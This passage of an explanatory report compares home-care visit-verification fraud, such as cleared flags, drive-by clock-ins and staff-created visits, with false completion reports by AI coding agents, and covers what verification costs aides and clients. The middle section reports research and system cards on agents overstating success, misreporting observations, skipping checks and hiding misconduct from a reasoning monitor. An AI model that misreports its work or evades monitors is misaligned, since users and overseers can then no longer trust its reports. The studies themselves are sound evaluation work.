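| Start and end times both adjusted by hand | 601 | 4.0% |

Wachira and Kiriama also found a weekly pattern of no live entries from Monday to Thursday and a batch of backdated ones on Friday. To get between some consecutive visits, the caregiver would have had to travel at 87 to 230 miles an hour. Wachira and Kiriama call these speeds "mathematical proof" that someone fabricated the locations.

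They put the agency's potential financial exposure from the unverified visits at $246,610. This is the value of the visits at Medicaid rates, not an estimate of fraud.

Most of the patterns could have innocent explanations. Five visits in six were flagged, so a flag does little to identify the false ones. The agency's geofence may have been too small, its client addresses may have been wrong, or the phones may have sent no location. Missing locations could account for many of the flags, because the system recorded a check-in distance for only 4,983 visits, which leaves at least 7,700 flagged visits without one.

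Where the system recorded a distance, the median was 391 metres and the mean was almost 13 kilometres. A minority of very distant check-ins, including one from 97.5 miles away, pulled up the mean. Ordinary GPS error is usually smaller than 391 metres, though a badly mapped address could explain a distance that large.

The check-ins from more than 10 kilometres away are harder to dismiss. They make up 9% of all visits but 28% of those with a recorded distance. Assuming those visits were spread evenly among clients, the agency would need to have the wrong address for about 34 of its 120 clients to explain them all. Some caregivers may also have forgotten to check in and done it later from home. A checker could test these explanations by comparing distances across clients and caregivers. If every caregiver who visits a client appears to be 12 kilometres away, the address is probably wrong. But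 the agency has reason to question a caregiver who appears far away from all her clients.

An impossible speed between visits shows that a recorded time or location is wrong, or that two people used the same login. It does not show that anyone meant to deceive, so it is weaker evidence than Wachira and Kiriama claim. They divided the straight-line distance between consecutive locations by the time between them. Roads are longer than straight lines, so this method if anything understates the speeds, but a single wrong time can still produce an absurd result. For example, if two clients live 23 miles apart and an aide drives between them in 30 minutes, her speed is 46 miles an hour. If someone later enters her checkout from the first visit as 24 minutes after she actually left, the recorded gap shrinks to 6 minutes and the speed rises to 230 miles an hour.

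The Friday batches would be a serious problem if office staff were typing in a week of visits from memory, but they could also be records that caregivers made on time, because some devices, such as New Mexico's tablets, store visits and upload them later. The agency could find out which by comparing when a device captured each visit with when the record reached the system.

The eight-minute visits are the most suspicious. Under the Massachusetts rounding rule, eight minutes is the shortest visit that earns a 15-minute billing unit. For services billed in units, the rule explains why the recorded length is eight minutes, but it also gives a caregiver or an agency a reason to record eight minutes when the visit was shorter or never happened.

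One employee recorded 1,304 of the 1,992 eight-minute visits. Eight-minute visits made up 90.5% of that employee's visits, compared with 5% for everyone else at the agency. The pattern lasted all five months and covered four types of service. Genuine visits can be very short, for example when a nurse only gives medication, but even a nurse who leaves as soon as she can bill will sometimes take nine or ten minutes. Most likely, a person or software entered a standard length. The employee may still have made the visits, but the recorded times do not show how long they lasted.

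It is unclear how typical this agency is. Wachira and Kiriama telephoned 20 others on June 15 and 16, 2026, and none agreed to take part. Another agency said its visit data were problematic and it didn't want to draw attention to them. Wachira and Kiriama conclude that agencies widely know about weaknesses in their records. That agency's admission supports their conclusion, but the fact that the 20 others didn't take part is weak evidence for it. Wachira and Kiriama submitted the preprint on June 16, so those agencies had at most two days to decide whether to share client records with outside researchers.

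### How agencies clear flags before the state sees them

At the Massachusetts agency, far more visits had a GPS flag than were unverified, so at least 9,350 visits (62% of the total) had a flag and still counted as verified. Either the flag did not block verification or someone had cleared it.

Wachira and Kiriama observed how a second agency cleared its flags. Like many agencies, it keeps its visit records in commercial software, which later sends them to the state's aggregator. The software, made by Axxess, holds flagged visits in an "Exception Center". An employee opens a flagged visit, selects a reason code, types a signature and clicks a button. The visit then counts as verified, even if the original check-in was in the wrong place. The agency reported a compliance rate of 96%.

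Axxess's customer support told Wachira and Kiriama that most agencies use the Exception Center and that an agency can use it to reach 100% compliance. Customer support at WellSky, another software company, confirmed that agencies can change flagged visits to verified before sending them to the state. A telephone call with a support worker is not a formal company statement, but Axxess's help pages show the same steps.

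A high compliance rate may therefore reflect how diligently staff clear flags. Suppose two agencies each make 1,000 visits. The first has 950 records with no flags, and its staff clear the flags on another 10. The second has 200 records with no flags, and its staff clear the flags on another 760. Both agencies report 96% compliance, although the first has nearly five times as many records that were never flagged.

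Honest agencies have to correct records too, but the state may receive only the corrected version. New York's comptroller raised the same concern in the 2024 audit. Today's General Counsel reports that care providers there could adjust visit records by hand and the state could not see the changes.

Wachira and Kiriama recommend that agencies report GPS-verified and manually verified visits separately. They also recommend random audits of manually verified visits and compulsory audits for agencies that have too many of them. The Massachusetts threshold for "auto-verified" visits is a step in this direction because it counts only records that the agency has not touched. By that measure, one of the two imaginary agencies would score 95% and the other 20%.

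### Checking in without giving care

A record can also be false even if no one has corrected it. Quality assurance staff at a third Massachusetts agency described "drive-by" clock-ins to Wachira and Kiriama. The caregiver checks in within the geofence, perhaps from a car outside the home, but never goes in. The recorded time and location are accurate, so the system does not flag the visit. Wachira and Kiriama therefore recommend hardware that the caregiver can use only inside the home.

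Proving that an aide never entered the client's home requires evidence from outside the visit system. In November 2026, New York prosecutors charged an aide whose reported visits were contradicted by footage from a surveillance camera at the entrance to the client's home, according to *10 New York home health aides arrested in Medicaid fraud cases* (2026). Her case involves time sheets, but the same footage would also contradict electronic check-ins.

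Some aides clock in without going near the home and rely on nobody looking at the location. The Arkansas Attorney General's *Attorney General Griffin Secures Conviction of Lepanto Woman for Medicaid Fraud* describes an aide who used her cell phone to clock in and out for two children while she was not at or near their home. She billed for 224.75 hours, worth $4,602.88. Investigators learned of it from an anonymous tip. A court convicted her of a misdemeanour, gave her a 12-month suspended jail sentence and ordered her to repay $3,150.

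In a Maryland case, an aide kept clocking in by cell phone while her client, who was her grandmother, was in hospital on 12 occasions and away on a long vacation without her. The judge suspended the aide's entire five-year sentence, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *California Woman’s Entire 5 Year Sentence Suspended After Committing Medicaid Fraud* (2025).

An aide who carries a client's registered cell phone can check in from anywhere, which can make her absence harder to detect. In June 2026, Arkansas charged an aide with using several cell phones to create the required check-ins while she was absent. According to the Arkansas Attorney General's *Attorney General Griffin Announces Five Medicaid Fraud Arrests* (2026), she billed Medicaid for about $108,380.

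### Clients who take part

An aide who skips a visit is less likely to be caught if the client helps her. Staff at a fourth Massachusetts agency suggested to Wachira and Kiriama that a client could help with a second registered device, though they raised this only as a theoretical weakness.

In August 2026, federal prosecutors in Philadelphia charged two aides and two clients over a similar scheme that allegedly led Medicaid to pay about $445,000, according to the IRS's *Dozens charged with health care fraud in federal and state cases* (2026). The clients allegedly clocked in for the aides. One aide was in jail at some of those times, and the other was in hospital or at another job. If a client checks in from her own home, the GPS reading is correct and a geofence cannot catch the fraud. A face or voice check on the aide would make this fraud harder.

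Clients may take part in the fraud for a share of the money. Another Philadelphia aide allegedly paid kickbacks to clients and billed $400,000, mostly for times when he was travelling, at the gym or selling drugs. In a third Philadelphia case, the client had a construction job during some of the hours when he was supposedly receiving care. Prosecutors still have to prove all these charges.

Collusion also makes clients' confirmation of visits less reliable. In October 2025, Arkansas charged a mother with taking kickbacks and confirming details of care that her children had supposedly received, according to the Arkansas Attorney General's *Attorney General Griffin Announces 7 Arrests*.

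A telephone check can fail even when the client does not help deceive the agency. The Missouri Attorney General describes a man who billed for his uncle's care while the uncle was an inpatient at a rehabilitation facility. The agency's case workers tried to reach the uncle every month, but the nephew told them his uncle was busy. The nephew's false claims totaled $4,975, and after his conviction he had to pay $9,975.

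### Visits created by agency staff

Care agencies can create false visits in more ways than aides can, because agencies register employees and clients and also correct visit records.

A woman in Trumann, Arkansas, worked for an agency both as an aide and in the office. The Arkansas Attorney General's *Attorney General Griffin Announces Conviction of Trumann Woman for Medicaid Fraud* reports that she created a fictitious employee profile for her son and used it to bill for care that nobody provided. As an aide, she paid the guardian of two children kickbacks for approving false timesheets. The original charges also accused her of using alternative numbers to clock in and out falsely through the telephone system.

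Owners can do the same on a larger scale. The owner of a Missouri agency submitted false EVV records for three clients who had died and one who was in hospital. In Philadelphia, the owners of Benevolent Home Health allegedly billed for work by an aide who had died and by one owner's husband while he was in federal custody. The IRS's *The Fraud Division announces charges against 19 defendants* (2026) reports that Medicaid paid about $224,000 for this supposed work and refers to hundreds of false clock-ins and clock-outs.

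At another agency elsewhere in Pennsylvania, the four co-owners and managers allegedly made the verification calls themselves, each reporting that they were giving care when they were not with the client (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2025, *Bucks County Home Care Company and Its Owners and Managers Charged*). Each faces one count of conspiracy and 20 counts of health care fraud.

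An agency's owner can also organize the fraud. The former owner of ComfortZone Home Health Care, near Philadelphia, pleaded guilty to assigning phony caregivers to clients, approving kickbacks and recruiting clients into the scheme. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Former Owner of Montgomery County-Based Home Care Agency Jailed* reports a $1.76 million fraud and a sentence of 17 months to 10 years. Prosecutors had charged her, the agency and 18 other people, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Owner of Montgomery County-Based Home Care Agency and 19 Others Charged* (2024).

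Checking the aide's phone or fingerprint does little to stop an agency from reporting false visits if it can enter a whole visit by hand, as agencies in Colorado can.

### How investigators exposed the visits

Visit data can hide a fraud for years and later help prove it. A Missouri man worked as a paid attendant for his father-in-law, who moved to a senior living facility in 2021. According to the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Hanaway Obtains Medicaid Fraud Guilty Plea* (2026), the attendant stopped providing care but clocked in and out 509 times over the next two years. The client and his grandson both told investigators that the visits had stopped.

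The attendant's check-ins also recorded exact times, which investigators could compare with records from his other job. On 344 of the 509 occasions, he was working as a security guard at a grocery store. A timesheet with only weekly totals would have been much harder to disprove.

Location data showed that an aide in West Memphis, Arkansas, was not at or near her clients' homes at the times she had claimed, according to the Arkansas Attorney General's *Attorney General Griffin Secures Conviction of West Memphis Woman for Medicaid Fraud*. Prosecutors did not say whether the data came from the visit system or another source, such as her phone company. If they came from the visit system, the evidence was available when she submitted her claims, but nobody acted on it in time to prevent the false billing.

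| Defendant | Conviction | Sum involved | Sentence or order | Effect of the visit data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aide, West Memphis, Arkansas | Medicaid fraud | $15,437 billed, according to the charge | Five years' probation, $500 fine, $11,317 restitution | Exposed the fraud, if the location data came from the visit system |
| Attendant, Missouri | Health care fraud | $37,819 paid | Five years' probation, $47,819 in restitution and penalties | Hid the fraud, then helped to prove it |
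| Agency owner, Missouri | Medicaid fraud | $5,125 paid for 155 false dates | $13,129 in restitution, damages and penalties | Hid the fraud, but dates of death and hospital care contradicted it |
| Aide and office worker, Trumann, Arkansas | Medicaid fraud, two counts | $74,580 in restitution | Two years in prison, eight more suspended | Hid the fraud, according to the charges |

Payers could catch some false visits by comparing visit records with each other. Pennsylvania prosecutors charged an aide who allegedly claimed to be caring for as many as seven clients at once and, on more than 1,100 occasions, to have worked over 24 hours in a day. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday’s Medicaid Fraud Control Section Charges SE Pa. Pair* dates her claims to between 2020 and 2023 and puts them at $1.2 million. Each visit might look plausible alone. A search for overlapping shifts would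 reveal that the same aide had reported being in seven homes at once, but Colorado's method of matching visits to claims would not.

Prosecutors' cases cannot show which method is most common, because they over-represent false visits that other records can disprove. A death certificate, a jail log or a second employer's timesheet can directly contradict a reported visit. A drive-by clock-in leaves no such evidence, so it may go undetected unless the client complains or a camera records the entrance. The lack of drive-by cases among these convictions is therefore no reason to think the practice is rare.

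## False completion reports from AI agents in everyday use

A false report in everyday use usually becomes evidence only if somebody notices it, unlike in controlled tests, where researchers choose the tasks and check every report. The evidence comes from recorded sessions between software developers and coding agents, complaints on public forums, news reports, and AI companies' tests and monitoring of their own models. Most of it concerns software work, because agents are used most and recorded best there.

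### Complaints in 20,574 coding sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 in which people worked with coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code. Most came from chat histories that users had published alongside their code. The other 5,785 came from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions whose users had agreed to public logging.

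Tang and colleagues looked for episodes of misalignment, which they define as breakdowns visible in the conversation because the user objects or corrects the agent. They used the language model GPT-5.4 to list possible episodes in each session with supporting quotations, then to discard those that the quotations did not support, which cut the list from 29,896 to 16,118. Two people reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine.

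GPT-5.4 then labelled each episode with one or more types. It labelled 22.58% as inaccurate self-reporting, meaning that the agent misstated the status of its own work. In one example, a user asked an agent to recheck every part of a task and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. When the user tried the feature, it failed because a database column was missing.

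The 22.58% is a share of episodes, not of sessions or reports. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, or 18 for every 100 sessions, though some sessions probably had several. We cannot infer from this how many of the agents' reports were false, because an episode counts only if the user noticed the problem and complained in the chat. The data leave out users who fixed the code without complaining and users who believed a false report and never found out.

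From February 2025 to April 2026, users raised fewer problems per message, but a larger share of those problems involved agents' false reports about their own work. Such reports may still have become rarer. In a hypothetical case, users first raise 20 problems per 100 messages, 15% of them about false reports, and later raise 10, 25% of them about false reports. Complaints about false reports would then fall from 3 per 100 messages to 2.5.

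The share of inaccurate self-reports may also have risen because people changed tools. Command-line agents, to which users tend to delegate larger tasks, accounted for more of the later sessions. Inaccurate self-reports made up 26.66% of their episodes, compared with 20.36% for agents built into a code editor. When Tang and colleagues analysed each group separately, the share still rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

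### Four kinds of unfaithful claim

Yang, He and colleagues studied such reports more closely in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They call a claim unfaithful if the agent's records contradict or do not support it. They started with 1,221 SWE-chat episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting, and kept those in which the agent admitted the problem after the user challenged it. They could classify 339 claims by checking them against the records.

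| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported that all changes were in place to let users pick a domain from a list, but other controls on the same page still required typing |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, but it had added only four |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent explained a missing message by saying that the program never prints it in a trial run, but the user had a trial run that contained it |
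| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was part of a set of changes that had joined the main program over an hour before the fix existed |

Some claims belong to two categories, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

The shares cover only claims that a user challenged and an agent then admitted were wrong. A user can find out that a feature doesn't work by trying it, whereas a wrong explanation of a fault may go unnoticed for months. Overstated success may therefore make up a smaller share of all unfaithful claims than of the claims counted here.

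### A real edit with no effect

Many of the agents in these cases had done real work. In one session, a user reported that a program was failing because its database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them at startup and told the user that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors.

When the user challenged the claim, the agent looked again at the routine that was supposed to create the tables. The routine skipped any block of database commands that began with a comment (a note for human readers). Every block began with one, so it skipped them all.

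A checker can readily use a log of the agent's actions to answer two of the four questions about reported work: whether the event happened and whether it was the event claimed. The agent did edit the program, and it added the code it described. But the log entry for the edit would look the same whether or not the repair succeeded, so it does not show whether the work was good. The user found that out by restarting the server.

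The log can still help a reader judge the quality of the work. If it is complete and contains no test of the database between the edit and the report, the agent had no test result to support its claim. A skilled reader could also have found the fault in the code itself, as the agent eventually did, but a visit record doesn't let a reader inspect the care itself.

In another session, an agent sent out a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but its result showed an older version of the program. Later checks found the old version still running and the new one not yet started. By comparing the version numbers, a reader could have seen that the health check wasn't evidence about the fix.

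### Unfaithful claims in sampled reports

Yang and colleagues measured how common unfaithful claims are, whether or not a user complains, by drawing 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and taking one report from each where they could. They kept 435 reports that described work the agent had done. One researcher compared each report with the records made before it, and another verified the labels. A claim counted as unfaithful only if it asserted something that the records contradicted or did not establish, so a missing test alone was not enough.

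They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%). Among those 162 reports, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

This is better evidence of how often the problem occurs than a count of complaints, because it doesn't depend on what users noticed. But the 37% includes more than false claims that a task was finished, since a report with one wrong number counts the same as a report on work that was never delivered. The true share of unfaithful reports could also be higher, because the researchers did not count claims as unfaithful when the records couldn't settle them.

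The sample may also overrepresent people who are enthusiastic about agents, because SWE-chat's users work on public projects and agreed to share their logs. Logs are added when a user saves the agent's work to the project, so abandoned sessions may be missing. Yang and colleagues therefore present the 37.24% as a description of their sample, not as an estimate for all coding agents.

### An automatic check of the report

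Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a program that uses GPT-6 Astra to check reports. It picks out the checkable claims in a report, compares each with the earlier records, and gives a verdict with the evidence for it. The four categories guide what it looks for. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same reports and records and asked it only to find any unfaithful claims.

The main score in this comparison is macro-F1, which builds on two simpler measures. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are unfaithful. Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the checker flags. F1 combines them in a way that gives a low score if either is low:

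F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

FaithDetector identified unfaithful claims with 90.93% precision and 86.98% recall, which gives an F1 of 88.91%. Its F1 for faithful claims was 97.21%, and its macro-F1, the average of the two, was 93.06%.

Averaging the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims matters because most claims in this test were faithful. A checker that approved every claim would have been right 79% of the time, but its F1 for unfaithful claims would have been zero and its macro-F1 about 44%.

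The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Result | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged | 421 of 484 | 289 of 484 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 42 of 1,872 | 78 of 1,872 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector caught the difference and the baseline did not. In another case, FaithDetector was too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation had created a certain file. The agent had not checked for the file, but such installations normally create it.

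FaithDetector still missed about one in eight unfaithful claims. The score also leaves out claims that the researchers could not settle from the records, which may be the ones a user most needs help with. FaithDetector reads the records but does not run the program, so it often cannot determine whether an untested feature works. If agents' reports were more accurate, a larger share of its flags would be false alarms.

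Yang and colleagues designed FaithDetector and also decided which claims were unfaithful, so the detector and the labels may share mistakes. They recommend it as an aid to human reviewers and warn that agents trained to satisfy an imperfect detector might learn to evade it.

### The work of checking

Yang and colleagues followed 286 cases from the disputed report until work on the problem ended. After challenging the report, users sent an average of 4.3 more messages, and the agent's responses and tool calls took an average of 12.71 minutes. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.57 minutes, but one case in ten took more than 32 minutes.

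These minutes do not measure the user's labour. They leave out the time users spent reading, testing and typing, and any checking they did before the challenge. They also include time the agent spent finishing or repairing the work, some of which would have been necessary even if the first report had been honest. The extra effort is clearer in the to-do list case, where the agent had already created the four new items but still had to recount the list, correct a project file and deliver the correction.

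Yang and colleagues also classified 40.28% of users' messages in these exchanges as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% in other SWE-chat sessions. The share was still 30.71% without the initial challenges. Some of this dissatisfaction may have been with software that still didn't work rather than with the report.

Agents rarely corrected themselves without being asked. In Tang and colleagues' data, which cover all kinds of misalignment, only 9.33% of episodes were visibly resolved in the conversation. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the user objected; in 2.99%, it corrected itself; and in the rest, the user took over.

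Yang and colleagues suggest that reports should separate what the agent has tested from what it has not. For example, an agent could report that a program still needs to be tested with its actual services, instead of assuring the user that it should start normally. No one has tested whether such reports would save users time.

### Complaints on Reddit

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Kim and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user who found that supervising an agent took several times longer than doing the work alone. They collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 on eight Reddit forums, and used a language model to identify 6,623 complaints about how an agent had carried out delegated work. Of these complaints, 679 (10.3%) were about agents that misrepresented what they had done. A larger share, 15.4%, were about agents that kept running without making progress.

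People are more likely to post about unusual or infuriating failures, and they cannot complain about a false report they still believe. Mittal and colleagues therefore did not use Reddit to estimate how common each failure is. When they surveyed 73 experienced users, they found no relationship between how often a type of failure appeared on Reddit and how many of those users had experienced it.

Each person in the survey read short scenarios about five of the 23 types of failure and rated how serious each type was and how easy it would be to notice. People generally thought the types they considered more serious were harder to notice. They rated misrepresented work as both serious and hard to notice. However, only 14 to 17 people rated each type, and some were imagining a failure they had never experienced.

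When asked how they would respond, users whose agent had misrepresented its work often described checking the work by hand. Users whose agent had overstepped its authority more often proposed restricting its permissions. One participant had started reading every code change before accepting it, instead of trusting the agent's summary. This checking uses up some of the time the user hoped to save by delegating.

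### What AI companies disclose

Companies often release a new model with a system card, which describes the model's abilities, test results and risks. Several cards from 2026 discuss false reports of work.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work in coding tasks four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The misrepresentations included false reports of completed actions and checks. In another test, where a search tool was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the instructions its products use to discourage it. The tests can therefore be used to compare the two models, but they do not show how often customers receive false reports.

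OpenAI also ran a simulation based on 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continued the same conversations, while another language model simulated the results of their tool calls. A monitor flagged misconduct of low or moderate severity in 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. The flags cover many kinds of misconduct besides overclaiming success, so neither figure is a rate of false reports.

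The difference between the models may also be smaller than it looks. The monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal misconduct in that reasoning. Its reasoning also more often showed awareness of being tested, in 9.6% of the simulated tasks compared with 2.8% for its predecessor.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, lists examples from the company's own work in which the model fell short of human researchers. The model reported that a software release was healthy without checking enough, said it had tested some work from end to end when it had not, and concluded from a test it had not run that it had found a security problem. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the card, puts the number of internal sessions at 886 and describes six recurring patterns of failure,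 including skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort. Anthropic picked the examples to illustrate the model's weaknesses, so they do not show how often it made false reports.

The same card includes a test of whether the model summarized its code honestly. Digital Applied (2026), in a review for engineering teams, reports that 4.6% of the model's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

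Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, reports that the model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But when instructed to state something it knew to be false, it complied more often than other recent Claude models if it judged the harm to be low. A model can therefore improve at reporting task completion accurately without becoming more honest in other ways.

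The companies can examine sessions in which no user complained, which outsiders usually can't. But they decide what to test, monitor and publish, and they benefit commercially from showing that a new model is better than the last.

### Incidents in the press

Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, recounts a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user asked Claude Code to go through each of 80 files, flag any problems and fix what it could. The agent said it had done all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. The incident closely resembles the benchmark tasks in which agents claimed to have reviewed files they had never opened. The story is second-hand and does not identify the user, so it is weaker evidence than a published transcript.

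Another incident is better documented but concerns effort more than false reports. In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group at the chip maker AMD, published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions. She concluded that the agent had become "lazy", cutting its reasoning short and choosing the easiest action over the best one. Anthropic later blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. An agent's good record may therefore not predict how it will perform after an update, even one meant only to shorten its answers.

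According to Nolan, OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that Codex sometimes claimed to have finished extremely difficult or impossible tasks, such as modifying code that did not exist.

### Agreement with the controlled tests

In everyday use, as in the benchmarks, agents sometimes report more than they have done, often alongside work they really did. The two sets of rates aren't comparable, because Yang and colleagues counted reports with any unfaithful claim, including reports on successful work, while most of the benchmark rates cover only tasks that the agent failed or left incomplete.

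OpenAI and Anthropic report fewer false claims from their newer models, while Tang and colleagues found that false reports made up a growing share of users' complaints. Both findings can be true if other faults declined faster than false reports did. Tang and colleagues' sessions end in April 2026, before the release of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so they cannot show whether the improvements in the companies' tests have reached users.

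## What verification costs caregivers and clients

Checking a coding agent's report takes up the time of the person who asked for the work, but in home care much of the burden of checking falls on aides and their clients. They describe lost time, late pay, less privacy, fewer trips out and strained relationships, though some also value the records. Under the Cures Act, EVV should be "minimally burdensome", but the act gives states little guidance on how to achieve that.

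### Who the researchers asked

*Impact of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) on Personal Care Services Workers* (Miller, Breslin and Chapman, 2021), a study from the University of California, San Francisco, gives the most detailed account of how these systems work day to day. The researchers interviewed 12 clients and eight workers by telephone. They chose Ohio, Illinois and Texas because those states had started using EVV for personal care by late 2017, but they completed only one interview in Texas, partly because of the pandemic. Everyone they interviewed had experienced technical or practical problems.

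Mateescu interviewed advocates, activists, and twenty workers and clients across the country for *Electronic Visit Verification: The Weight of Surveillance and the Fracturing of Care*, a report from the research institute Data & Society. She concludes that states poorly understood how home care works when they introduced EVV, and that EVV shifted unacknowledged work onto aides and clients.

*Views of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) among home-based personal assistance services consumers* (Gallopyn and Iezzoni, 2020) uses interviews with 21 clients and 20 workers from the summer of 2018. The interview questions did not cover EVV, but 13 clients and 10 workers brought it up. Nine of these 23 people said something positive about it.

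The most recent of these interview studies, *Wage Theft and Technology in the Home Care Context* (Ming, Gong and colleagues, 2024), is about pay. The interviewees were ten workers, three labour organizers, a lawyer and a bookkeeper in New York State.

Such interviews can show that EVV causes problems and how they arise, but not what share of aides lose pay or what share of clients stay at home. The samples are small, and the researchers found many participants through disability groups, unions and other advocacy organizations, whose members may have more complaints than most. People who direct their own care are also heavily represented, making up eight of Miller and colleagues' 12 clients and nine of Gallopyn and Iezzoni's 13. Clients and workers in agency care may be happier with EVV, since all four workers who told Gallopyn and Iezzoni they were satisfied worked for agencies.

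A broader survey, conducted by mail in early 2020, found milder views among clients (Sage, Mashinchi and colleagues, 2022, *Less time committed to care*). The most common response to its four statements about EVV was indifference. Clients agreed most with the statements that EVV interferes with their care and that it helps reduce fraud. Some indifferent clients may not have used EVV yet, because most states were behind schedule in introducing it.

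### Time spent on check-ins and corrections

One client told Miller and colleagues that logging in and out took her aides three or four minutes a shift. That is about 3% of a two-hour visit, or 12 to 16 minutes a day for an aide who visits four clients.

These minutes can come at a bad moment. Some clients need the toilet as soon as the aide arrives, and one said she had put off urgent needs so that the aide could log in on time. At the end of a shift, aides sometimes logged out on schedule in the middle of a task and then finished it off the clock.

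Correcting errors takes longer. In Ohio, one worker's state-issued device recorded her departure two or three minutes late, so she had to correct the time on a separate website. Workers in self-directed care usually made such corrections themselves, while agency workers relied on office staff and had to keep asking whether the corrections were done. Many workers still had to fill in paper timesheets. One client helped her aide with the EVV record, a paper timesheet and a third set of documents for the billing company.

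People on the employer's side also spend time on corrections. The bookkeeper Ming and colleagues interviewed, who handled payroll for self-directed clients, spent at least an hour a day contacting workers and clients about gaps in the records, for example because a worker had forgotten to clock out or the system had not registered the clock-out.

### Pay that arrives late or short

When pay depends on the visit record, an error in the record can delay an aide's wages. One client told Miller and colleagues that location errors held up her aides' pay for one to three weeks. GPS sometimes placed a visit at the house next door. Few aides can easily wait that long for their wages. In May 2020, the median hourly wage for personal care workers was $11.41 in Ohio, $13.46 in Illinois and $10.11 in Texas.

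In Arkansas, an aide's first paycheck under the new system never arrived, leaving her $900 short for two weeks of work. Her client, LeDanté Walker, had already bought her an extra phone for the app, and he spent all his emergency savings to support her. The writer Virginia Eubanks tells their story in an interview, *An app to track home health care aides has unintended effects* (McCarty Carino, 2021). Arkansas and its contractor replied in July 2021 that the rollout had been harder than they expected but they had solved the problems. Later that month, Eubanks said she was still hearing from aides owed wages from as far back as March.

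A worker in Ming and colleagues' study waited two weeks for her pay because her agency had found a problem with her timesheet and had not told her. She had to ask for another 72 hours to pay her phone bill. She also said that her employer had once asked her to report only 16 hours after she cared for a client for 24, so the record understated her work and she was paid for 16 hours. An organizer suggested that Medicaid might not cover more.

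EVV is only one possible cause of underpayment. Ming and colleagues study wage theft, an employer's failure to pay all the wages it legally owes. They cite a 2008 survey in New York City, eight years before the Cures Act, in which 90% of home care workers reported working off the clock and 83% reported not receiving overtime premiums. Complicated rules on overtime, travel and split shifts also cause mistakes, and the lawyer they interviewed thought many agencies underpaid workers deliberately. Electronic records can make deliberate underpayment easier if the employer can edit the hours without leaving a trace.

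Workers who logged in by telephone told Miller and colleagues that they couldn't look up their past check-in times. An aide in that position who suspects she was underpaid has only her own notes to compare with her paycheck.

### Tracking clients through their aides

A record of where an aide starts and ends her shift also shows where her client was. *Working against the Clock* (Mateescu, 2024) argues that EVV produces detailed data on clients' lives and habits, although its official purpose is to check on the worker. Shestack, a law student writing for the labour blog OnLabor, adds that location data can reveal a client's whole social network. That could endanger friends or relatives who are in the country illegally.

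Several people in all three states that Miller and colleagues studied did not know whether GPS was tracking them. Some in Ohio feared that the state's device tracked them all day. Federal guidance does not require continuous tracking, and their fear is not evidence that the device did it. But people who don't know when a device records their location may behave as if it is always recording.

For some people, EVV poses a physical risk. A client whose attacker was still stalking her had kept her address private by using a P.O. box, but EVV required her real address. An aide living in a domestic violence shelter quit because she didn't want the app on her phone.

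Some clients also objected to giving their Social Security numbers to log in, including one whose identity a former aide had already stolen. Verification doesn't require Social Security numbers, because a number used only for EVV could identify clients just as well.

### Limits on leaving home

Personal care is supposed to help people live in their communities, which includes going out. One client told Gallopyn and Iezzoni about meeting an aide downtown for about 20 minutes to empty a leg bag and get something to eat. Another asked an aide to stop at the grocery store on the way to the house, but the aide said she had to clock in first.

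Even clients whose care plans allowed visits outside the home usually had to register each location in advance, according to Miller and colleagues. Approval could take a long time, and some clients feared that asking for too many places would lead to refusals. Some shifts had to start and end at home even when the client was at work.

The system can discourage a trip without blocking it. Eubanks tells McCarty Carino about Kevin and his aide Melissa, who live together. They stopped to eat at a Pizza Hut on the way back from a doctor's appointment that had run late, and Melissa clocked out there. The next morning, her agency called to ask why. Arkansas described its geofence alerts as informational, but an aide who gets such a call may well decide to clock out at home next time.

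Eubanks also cites a 2020 survey by the National Council on Independent Living, a disability rights organization, in which a third of people using EVV said they stayed home more often because of it. They worried that the system would flag a visit as fraud and that someone would lose wages. The council opposes EVV and invited people to take part through its own newsletter, in an item titled *NCIL Survey to Document the Impact of Electronic Visit Verification*, so those who had suffered from EVV had more reason to respond.

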